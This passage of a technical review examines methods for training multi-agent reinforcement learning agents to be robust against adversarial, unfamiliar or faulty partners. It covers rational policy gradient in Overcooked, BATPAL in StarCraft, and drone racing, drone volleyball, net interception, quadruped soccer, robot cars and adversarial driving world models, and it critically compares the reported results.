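$$m \leftarrow m + \beta\, \nabla_m O(\theta'), \qquad O(\theta') = -J(\pi, \theta').$$

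Suppose $\theta$ and $m$ are single numbers, $U = \theta m$, and a lower $\theta$ hurts the agent more, so that $O(\theta') = -\theta'$. With $\theta = 0.2$, $m = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary's next update would raise $\theta$ to 0.25. The gradient of $O$ with respect to $m$ is −0.1, so the manipulator lowers $m$, which reduces the adversary's incentive to raise $\theta$. The manipulator can also look several steps ahead, which makes learning more stable.

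The adversary also trains a little with the agent, because otherwise the manipulator could do damage simply by leaving the adversary unprepared for the agent's behaviour. Too much of this training removes the manipulator's influence.

#### Results of rational training

Rationality made a large difference to adversarial diversity, a method that trains policies to do well with themselves and badly with one another. The table shows Overcooked scores in Cramped Room, where CoMeDi is an earlier attempt to prevent sabotage:

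| Method | With itself | With the other policy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 |

Agents trained with the first two methods blocked the plate dispenser when they met an unfamiliar partner, which made it look as though the methods had found incompatible ways of cooking. Agents trained with the rational version could not do this, and their policies were fully compatible. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen allows very little real variety.

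They also trained five runs per method and paired the resulting agents. In Forced Coordination, agents from rational diversity training did nearly perfectly with any partner. Two groups of self-play agents that differed only in how much randomness their training encouraged were completely incompatible. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, rational diversity training produced much better, though imperfect, cross-play scores than self-play.

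Direct attacks gave a more mixed picture. Lauffer and colleagues trained agents in the coin-collecting game, with each player's position hidden from the other, then froze them and trained two kinds of rational adversary. One minimised the agent's reward and the other maximised its regret:

| How the agent trained | Reward in training | Against harmful adversary | Against regret-seeking adversary |
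|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Rational diversity | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Rational harmful adversary | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rational regret-seeking adversary | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The harmful adversary almost completely missed the weaknesses in the first two agents. Training with a rational, regret-seeking adversary gave the most consistent protection, although training reward was 0.05 lower than with self-play. Restricting the adversary's behaviour and changing its goal therefore worked better here than only restricting its behaviour.

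Rational policy gradient slows adversarial diversity roughly threefold and needs a lot of data to estimate its gradients. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that training ends with a rational adversary.

#### Rational partners can still be harsh

A rational adversary can still make an agent conservative. In Chicken, staying on course is the best response to a driver who swerves, so the adversary may do it every time. Lauffer and colleagues found that their agent learned to swerve, as it did with an unrestricted adversary. The same applies to the driver with the green light from the previous section. Running the red light is rational if that driver always waits, so the rationality constraint would allow it.

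Requiring competence and requiring rationality also exclude different partners. Wang and colleagues point out that a best response only has to play well in the states it reaches with its chosen partner. The robot chef's ideal partner never triggers the safety stop, so the chef can be rational and still refuse to work with anyone else, which ROTATE would penalise.

Conversely, a competent partner may do needless harm. Lauffer and colleagues use this cooperative game, in which the agent picks a row:

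| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

D is worse than C whatever the agent does, so no rational partner would choose it. But if the agent plays B, the agent's regret is 1.9 with D and 1 with C. Under the simple competence rule, D scores $1.9 + 0.9\lambda$ and C scores $1 + \lambda$, so the partner prefers D unless $\lambda$ is above 9. Checking more states does not help, because the game has only one state.

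### Preparing for several levels of harm

A team may also have to handle a member that is broken or controlled by an attacker, and that member may not act rationally. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, train a team to handle several kinds of failure and to infer which one it faces. They object to using a single worst-case adversary because real failures may be quite different from it and the search for it can get stuck.

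Their method, BATPAL, starts with a reference policy for a fully cooperative team. If the team normally earns $V_{\max}$, and $V_{\min}$ when one member does as much damage as possible, the severity of an adversary $\rho$ is

$$\eta_\rho = \frac{V_{\max} - V_\rho}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}},$$

where $V_\rho$ is what the reference team earns with that adversary in it. If these returns are 100, 20 and 60, the severity is $40/80 = 0.5$. BATPAL divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal levels and searches for the worst adversary within each. With four levels, this example belongs to the second. The team trains against all the levels, as well as with no adversary, and each agent estimates from what it observes whether a teammate has turned and how severe the attack is.

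Kazari and Dán tested the method in foraging, navigation and two StarCraft battles. The table shows win rates in the smaller battle, with five agents. Only the teams in the last column had trained for the attacks they faced:

| Attack | BATPAL | Adversary population | Ordinary training | Training for that attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 96% | 100% |
| Minimises team reward | 72% | 20% | 0% | 75% |
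| Harmful but harder to detect | 52% | 21% | 10% | 83% |
| Hardest to detect | 71% | 74% | 38% | 90% |

The second column shows results for the method of Vinitsky and colleagues. BATPAL protected the team without reducing its win rate under normal conditions, which is what a less pessimistic method should do. Kazari and Dán's description of its performance as "almost no-regret" fits only the first attack here. Against the second, BATPAL was 31 percentage points behind a team that knew the type of attack and had trained for it.

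The severity levels and the agents' estimates both mattered. When Kazari and Dán removed the estimates, the win rate against the most damaging attack fell from 72% to 33%. When they instead replaced the levels with four fixed adversaries, it fell to 42%. The fixed adversaries differed in severity and in how easy they were to detect, so training against varied adversaries was not enough to match the full method.

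### What each method needs to know in advance

Littman's minimax criterion requires only a set of possible opponents. The less pessimistic methods need more information, and each depends on that information being right:

| Method | What the designer supplies | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Nash response | A model of the opponent and the chance that it is right | The opponent abandons the modelled behaviour |
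| Strategically robust equilibrium | A radius or penalty and a way to measure distance | A stranger follows a distant convention |
| ROTATE | Weights for the partner's competence | Low weights allow sabotage, and high ones make partners too easy |
| Rational policy gradient | The co-players' true reward functions | A co-player is faulty, careless or has other goals |
| BATPAL | A reference policy, severity levels and a prior over them | More than one agent turns, or attacks of similar severity need different replies |

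A poker program with thousands of recorded hands can estimate a model, but a robot that will meet strangers may have no comparable data. Its designer is more likely to know what the strangers want than how they will act, which favours the rationality constraint. If partners may malfunction, severity levels are a better fit, because the rationality constraint rules out the malfunctions the robot needs to handle. Numerical settings are harder to justify from such knowledge. The best competence weights in ROTATE differed between foraging and Counter Circuit, so a designer would have to tune them on partners kept out of training. Those partners would then act as a prior.

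## Evidence from robots

Physical limits on a robot's opponents rule out many of the worst cases that an unrestricted adversary would find. A racing drone, for example, cannot stop instantly in front of a rival or fly through a gatepost. Researchers can also measure, in seconds or points, how much caution reduces performance. A drone that keeps well clear of its rivals crashes less often but may lap more slowly.

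Trials on real robots are slow, and crashes break hardware. A researcher would need about 200 races with each method to distinguish a 90% finish rate from an 80% one by the usual statistical standards. Researchers therefore make nearly all comparisons between training methods in simulation.

A robot may fail because its opponent is unfamiliar or because the simulator was inaccurate about how its motors respond. Beating new opponents in the training simulator does not show that a policy can cope with real motors, and a policy that flies well on real hardware may have faced only opponents like those it trained with.

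### A league for drone racing

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drones to race in groups of four. Each drone weighs 220 grams and reaches 22 metres per second. A race is three laps of a 75-metre circuit with seven gates.

The league has a single learning agent. In 75% of cases, it races against earlier versions of itself, saved every 100 training rounds. Otherwise its opponents come from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these trained alone to fly the fastest possible lap and cannot see other drones, so they race recklessly. The other sixteen were saved at various stages of training from four agents that learned together in the same races.

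When the agent meets its own past, it draws saved version $k$ out of $K$ with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{k^{0.9}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} j^{0.9}}.$$

By the end of training $K$ is about 55, so the newest version is sampled with a probability of 3.4% and the oldest with 0.1%. Unlike AlphaStar's league, the racing league samples recent opponents more often regardless of how hard they are to beat, and none of its members trains to exploit the learning agent. It is therefore much closer to ensemble training than to minimax training.

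#### Simulated races

Geles and colleagues compared the league with three other ways of training. One group of policies trained alone, another consisted of four agents that learned together, and a third used fictitious self-play, which is the league without its fixed pool. The researchers put four saved policies from each method into a pool, drew 1,000 line-ups from it and ran each line-up from 64 sets of starting positions, for 64,000 four-drone races in all. They also raced each policy against copies of itself. Race completion is the share of the three laps that a drone covers before it crashes:

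| Training | Average lap | Races against mixed opponents | Races among four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.93 s | Failed to finish most races | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
| Four agents together | 5.02 s | Safer than training alone | About 60% completion |
| Fictitious self-play | 5.06 s | About 80% completion | About 90% completion |
| League | 4.96 s | Highest completion | About 90% completion |

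The league policy was only 0.03 seconds per lap slower than the policies that ignored other drones, so flying safely slowed it very little. The agents that had learned together overfitted to one another, as agents did in laser tag and Overcooked. They almost never collided with one another, because each had settled on its own racing line, but they crashed often when they raced copies of themselves.

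The league policy also held up better than the one from fictitious self-play when there were more drones than in training, although its completion rate fell to 56% with eight drones. It crashed in 23.3% of cases, averaged over races with one to eight drones, compared with 78.0% for the policies trained alone. Geles and colleagues attribute the league's advantage to practice against reckless racers. That explanation is plausible, but it also means that the races against mixed opponents favoured the league, because only the league agent had practised against both types of policy in the pool, those trained alone and those trained together.

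Whether the safer policy is better depends on the scoring. The policies trained alone took first place most often despite their many crashes, so they might be the better choice in a contest where only winning counts. The designer can also adjust the balance between safety and speed through the reward, which penalises a drone for colliding and for coming within 20 centimetres of another. A larger penalty for closeness made the drones safer and slower, so their caution comes partly from this penalty and not only from the variety of their opponents.

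Training against a good population of opponents did not make up for a network that handled information about them badly. When the researchers replaced the component that summarises the other drones' positions with a fixed list of those positions, the league policy crashed into gates more often than into opponents.

#### Real flights

Geles and colleagues then flew the league policy on real drones without further training. They raced it against copies of itself and against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion:

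| Type of race | Races | League policy's completion | Schaepper's completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two league drones | 3 | 100% | – |
| Three league drones | 3 | 100% | – |
| Four league drones | 3 | 90.9% | – |
| One league drone and Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53.3% |
| Three league drones and Schaepper | 4 | 91.7% | 58.3% |

Completion with four league drones was almost the same in flight as in simulation, which suggests the simulator was accurate enough for this purpose. The researchers prepared for the simulator's errors separately from choosing opponents. During training they varied each drone's thrust by up to 10% and its mass by up to 5%, delayed its commands by up to 40 milliseconds, and simulated the downward wind from other drones' propellers.

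The policy passed the test of racing an unfamiliar opponent, the human pilot Schaepper, with one mid-air contact between him and a league drone in nine races. His own crashes are weaker evidence that the policy is safer than a person, because he flew by the view from an onboard camera while a motion-capture system gave the league drones every competitor's position. He was also usually behind, and he said that falling behind early pushes a pilot into riskier lines. When he flew alone, he finished all ten trials.

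Only league training was tested in real races. The flights show that a league policy can work on hardware, but all the evidence that it is safer than the alternatives comes from simulation.

### Four methods in drone volleyball

In drone volleyball, an opponent can target a player's weakness, whereas racing drones can mostly ignore one another's plans. In *VolleyBots*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a simulator in which drones hit a ball over a net with a virtual racket. They used it to compare self-play, fictitious self-play and two versions of policy-space response oracles (PSRO), one with the uniform rule and one with the Nash rule.

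Each method had a budget of one billion simulation steps. Xu and colleagues then played 1,000 games between each pair of methods and trained a new opponent against each finished policy or population. They measured exploitability as the new opponent's win rate minus its expected win rate at equilibrium, in percentage points. In a symmetric game the equilibrium rate is 50%, so an exploitability of 10 means that the new opponent wins 60% of games.

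| Method | 1 v 1: exploitability | Win rate | Elo | 3 v 3: exploitability | Win rate | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 48.63 | 55% | 1072 | **25.76** | 59% | 1077 |
| Fictitious self-play | 30.41 | **63%** | 927 | 38.86 | 52% | 906 |
| Uniform PSRO | 18.51 | 35% | 854 | 49.48 | 28% | 750 |
| Nash PSRO | **10.74** | 47% | **1147** | 35.83 | **61%** | **1268** |

In the one-on-one game, fictitious self-play won the most games against the other methods, but Nash PSRO was much harder to exploit. Self-play won more than half its games, but a new opponent beat it almost every time.

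The Elo ratings deserve less weight than the other measures. In a round-robin where every pair plays equally often, settled ratings should rank the methods in roughly the same order as their win rates, but here they do not. Xu and colleagues used an update size of 168, so a single game between equally rated players moves each rating by 84 points, more than the 75-point gap between Nash PSRO and self-play in the one-against-one game.

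With three drones on each side, self-play had the lowest exploitability. It was also the equilibrium choice among the four methods, meaning none of the others beat it in direct matches. But its exploitability test differed from the others. For rallies, the researchers trained a new opponent against it as usual, while for serves they used an existing fictitious self-play policy without further training. That policy had not learned to exploit how self-play serves or receives serves, so the test may have missed weaknesses there.

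The ranking matters less in this version of the game because all four methods produced weak players. The drones learned to serve but developed no advanced teamwork. Xu and colleagues also wrote simple rules for when each drone should use separately trained skills such as passing and attacking, and a team following these rules beat one trained by self-play in 69.5% of 1,000 games. With six drones on each side, none of the four methods produced drones that could even serve the ball into the other court.

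Fictitious self-play also completed more rounds than PSRO on the same budget, because it continued training from the previous policy while PSRO trained every new policy from scratch. A larger budget could change the methods' ranking.

All these matches were simulated. The only real flights used one drone that repeatedly bumped a ball into the air. They tested whether a learned skill transferred to hardware, not how a team performs against opponents.

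### Drones that chase and escape

A drone that is trying to escape has a strong reason to look for its pursuers' weaknesses. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated three drones with nets that have ten seconds to catch a fourth. Their pursuers trained half the time against the latest evader and half the time against past evaders, with prioritised sampling of the hardest ones. For comparison, the researchers trained pursuers by plain self-play and against a single scripted evader. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 episodes in which each team caught each evader:

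| Pursuers' training | Scripted evader | Evader trained against scripted pursuers | Self-play evader | Evader from prioritised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scripted evader | 65.2 | 43.9 | 23.0 | 3.5 |
| Self-play | 69.3 | 62.5 | 50.9 | 22.5 |
| Prioritised past opponents | 88.1 | 91.3 | 93.3 | 88.4 |

The last column has the largest differences, but its evader had trained alongside the prioritised pursuers. The self-play evader gives a better test because the prioritised pursuers had never met it. They caught it in 93.3% of episodes, compared with 50.9% for the pursuers that had trained with it. They also caught the scripted evader more often than did the team that had trained only against it, so preparing for hard opponents did not lower performance against an easy one here.

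The pursuers trained with the scripted evader crashed in 84.3% of their episodes against the strongest evader, even though it did not attack them. Gavin and Bronz did not include pursuers trained on past opponents sampled with equal probability, so their results support keeping a pool of past opponents but cannot show how much the prioritised sampling added.

*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sampling rules in a game where a pursuer drone tries to keep an evader drone inside its cone of vision in a six-metre arena. Under plain self-play, the evader eventually stopped finding ways to escape, and the pursuer kept it in view more than 90% of the time in every training run. Training against pools of past opponents prevented this outcome. With prioritised sampling, the final pursuer kept each saved evader in view at least 82% of the time, though those evaders came from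 its own training run.

Tang and colleagues report that prioritised sampling, which trained agents against the hardest learned opponents, made them slightly more vulnerable to simple scripted ones in this game. Their table and text label the relevant figures differently, so the size of the effect is unclear. The finding still conflicts with the interceptor results, where the prioritised pursuers were best against every evader, scripted or learned.

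Tang and colleagues also flew their policies on real drones without retraining. The evader repeated tactics from simulation, such as dashing to one side and then slipping behind the pursuer. The researchers describe these manoeuvres but give no success rates, so the flights are evidence that the behaviour transfers to hardware but not that it beats new opponents. The interceptor drones have flown only in simulation.

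### Soccer robots and robot cars

Robots can also fail in situations that training did not include, even when the opponent stays the same. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained four-legged robots to play soccer against a pool of past opponents. For each training game, the researchers picked an opponent at random from the pool, with each equally likely to be chosen. Attackers and defenders took turns to train. When one side's score against the pool reached a set threshold, with a draw counting as half a win, the researchers saved a copy of that side and began training the other.

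The final pair of attackers won 89.2% of 1,000 simulated games against a scripted defender that only chased the ball. Their win rate fell to 81.9% when the defender started from a wider range of positions and to 68.9% when the attackers did. The defender followed the same script throughout, so the drop came from unfamiliar states, and training against a pool of opponents did not prevent it.

The study's largest difference came from how the robots were controlled, not from the pool. Robots that chose among separately trained skills won 98.3% of games against a stationary opponent, compared with 37.5% for robots that learned to control every joint directly. Su and colleagues did not train a team without the pool, so they cannot say how much the pool helped. In real matches, robots passed, scored and intercepted the ball, sometimes with a human teammate, but the researchers present these as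 individual cases without win rates.

*Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robustness to simulator error. Two teams of robot cars compete for blocks and ramps, with only enough material for one team to finish its building. Each team trains against a frozen copy of the other until it gains an advantage, with no pool of earlier opponents.

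Their training simulator runs fast because all the robots complete each action at the same moment. Real robots take longer to start from a standstill than to continue rolling, so they don't stay synchronized, and a plan that depends on two robots arriving together can fail. The researchers therefore ran the trained policies in a slower, more realistic simulator, saved some of the resulting states, and trained again from those states in the fast simulator. Gessler and colleagues had used a similar remedy in Overcooked, though their unfamiliar states came from new partners. Zhao and colleagues also tried randomly replacing 30% of actions with a stop.

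| Training | Competition: fast simulator | Realistic simulator | Joint building task: fast simulator | Realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.8% | 43.3% | 96.9% | 46.7% |
| Random stops | 73.3% | 46.7% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Saved states | 75.7% | 53.3% | 98.5% | 66.7% |
| Both | 72.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% | 76.7% |

A game in the competition counts as a success if either team finishes its building, so the success rate does not measure how well a team copes with a new rival. Each percentage from the realistic simulator also comes from only 30 episodes, and the improvement from 43.3% to 66.7% amounts to seven more successful games. For the physical cars, Zhao and colleagues show examples of play, including a car that drives into the other team's territory and obstructs it with a raised block, but they report no success rates.

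### An adversarial world model for driving

An unrestricted adversary could surround a car or ram it, and no driving policy could prevent the crash. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) train a driving policy, or planner, against a more plausible worst case. They start with a world model, a neural network trained on recorded traffic to predict how surrounding vehicles will move. They then train it to make a few of those vehicles act against the planner.

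If $\pi$ is the planner, $\nu$ the adversarial world model and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of attacking vehicles, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu,\, \mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(\pi, \nu, \mathcal{A})\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\mathcal{A}| \le 2,$$

where $U$ rewards progress and penalises collisions and other safety failures. A further constraint keeps the planner close to its original behaviour.

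#### Keeping the attack plausible

The attackers build their paths from the same small set of movements as ordinary vehicles in the model. The network receives a label showing whether a vehicle is an attacker or background traffic. The method also favours attackers whose behaviour looks realistic, and it adds a second attacker only when a separate predictor estimates that this will make the situation harder for the planner.

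With two attackers, the method calculates each one's contribution by switching that attacker back to normal driving and replaying the scene. Suppose the planner's utility is 0.90 in normal traffic, 0.70 with attacker A alone, 0.85 with attacker B alone and 0.40 with both. A's contribution is then 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45 and B's is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, while the pair together lowers the utility by 0.50. Each attacker's reward combines its own contribution with the pair's. B has little effect alone but a larger one when A is present, for instance by closing the gap that the planner would have used to avoid A.

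More aggressive attacks disrupted the planner more but made the traffic less realistic. The limits therefore deliberately exclude some of the worst cases, and the planner is not guaranteed to handle a driver who behaves in ways the world model cannot produce.

#### Training the planner

Nie and colleagues first trained the adversary against a frozen copy of the original planner, Plan-R1, then froze the adversary and trained the planner. When they instead alternated between training the two, one of three runs failed and training took 2.35 times as much computation.

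The planner's loss in each attack is the original planner's utility minus its own. The paper calls this regret, although it compares the planner with the original rather than with the best possible planner. Training gives extra weight to the attack with the larger loss. To protect performance in normal traffic, it also penalises the planner for doing worse there than the original and for changing its choices there too much.

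The scores below come from nuPlan, a simulation benchmark built from recorded driving, and InterPlan, which adds more difficult encounters with other road users. The last column shows what happened without the protection for ordinary driving:

| Test | Original planner | Adversarial training | Without the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, random scenes, traffic that reacts | 90.04 | 90.71 | 88.60 |
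| nuPlan, hard scenes, traffic that does not react | 77.45 | 80.05 | 80.20 |
| InterPlan, all scenes | 56.64 | 58.74 | – |
| InterPlan, rare situations | 34.89 | 40.70 | – |

Adversarial training did not worsen ordinary driving overall. When the researchers removed the protection, however, the planner scored lower in random scenes than it had before the training. Critics of minimax training expect this conservatism, but the protection prevented it with almost no loss of performance in the hard scenes. Even with its gains, the planner did not beat every alternative. A rule-based planner scored 69.64 on all InterPlan scenes and 45.93 on the rare ones.

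Adversarial training made the planner drive more cautiously, which the overall scores don't show. In a separate test with hard scenes and normal simulated traffic, its collision score rose from 89.15 to 93.38, meaning fewer collisions, while its progress score fell from 87.93 to 83.60. The combined score still rose from 75.86 to 77.67, though it might have fallen under a benchmark that gave more weight to progress.

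When the adversary controlled the traffic in the same scenes, the new planner lost 3.14 points and the original lost 4.15. The adversary had learned to attack the original planner, which may explain part of this difference. It also lowered the scores of five other planners, so its attacks were not specific to one planner. A stricter test would train another adversary against the finished planner. None of the driving took place on real roads.

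### No direct test of minimax against ensemble training

None of these seven studies directly compares minimax and ensemble training under equal budgets. The volleyball study comes closest. Its four methods had the same number of simulation steps, and one of them, PSRO, searches for an opponent that beats the current mixture of policies. But all four methods use self-play or a population, and none trains a single agent against a dedicated adversary.

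The racing study includes no minimax-trained drone, and the league's 27 hours of training exclude the time needed to produce its 20 fixed opponents. The driving study's main experiments compare the adversarial planner with existing planners and other versions of the same method, but not with a planner trained among a varied population of careful, impatient and reckless drivers. Vinitsky and colleagues trained simulated walking robots against one or more adversaries, which allows a closer comparison, though those adversaries were not rival players.

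The physical tests cannot settle the question either, because none compares two ways of choosing training opponents. The racing league's success and the driving planner's gains each show that a method can work in its own setting, but not which method is better.
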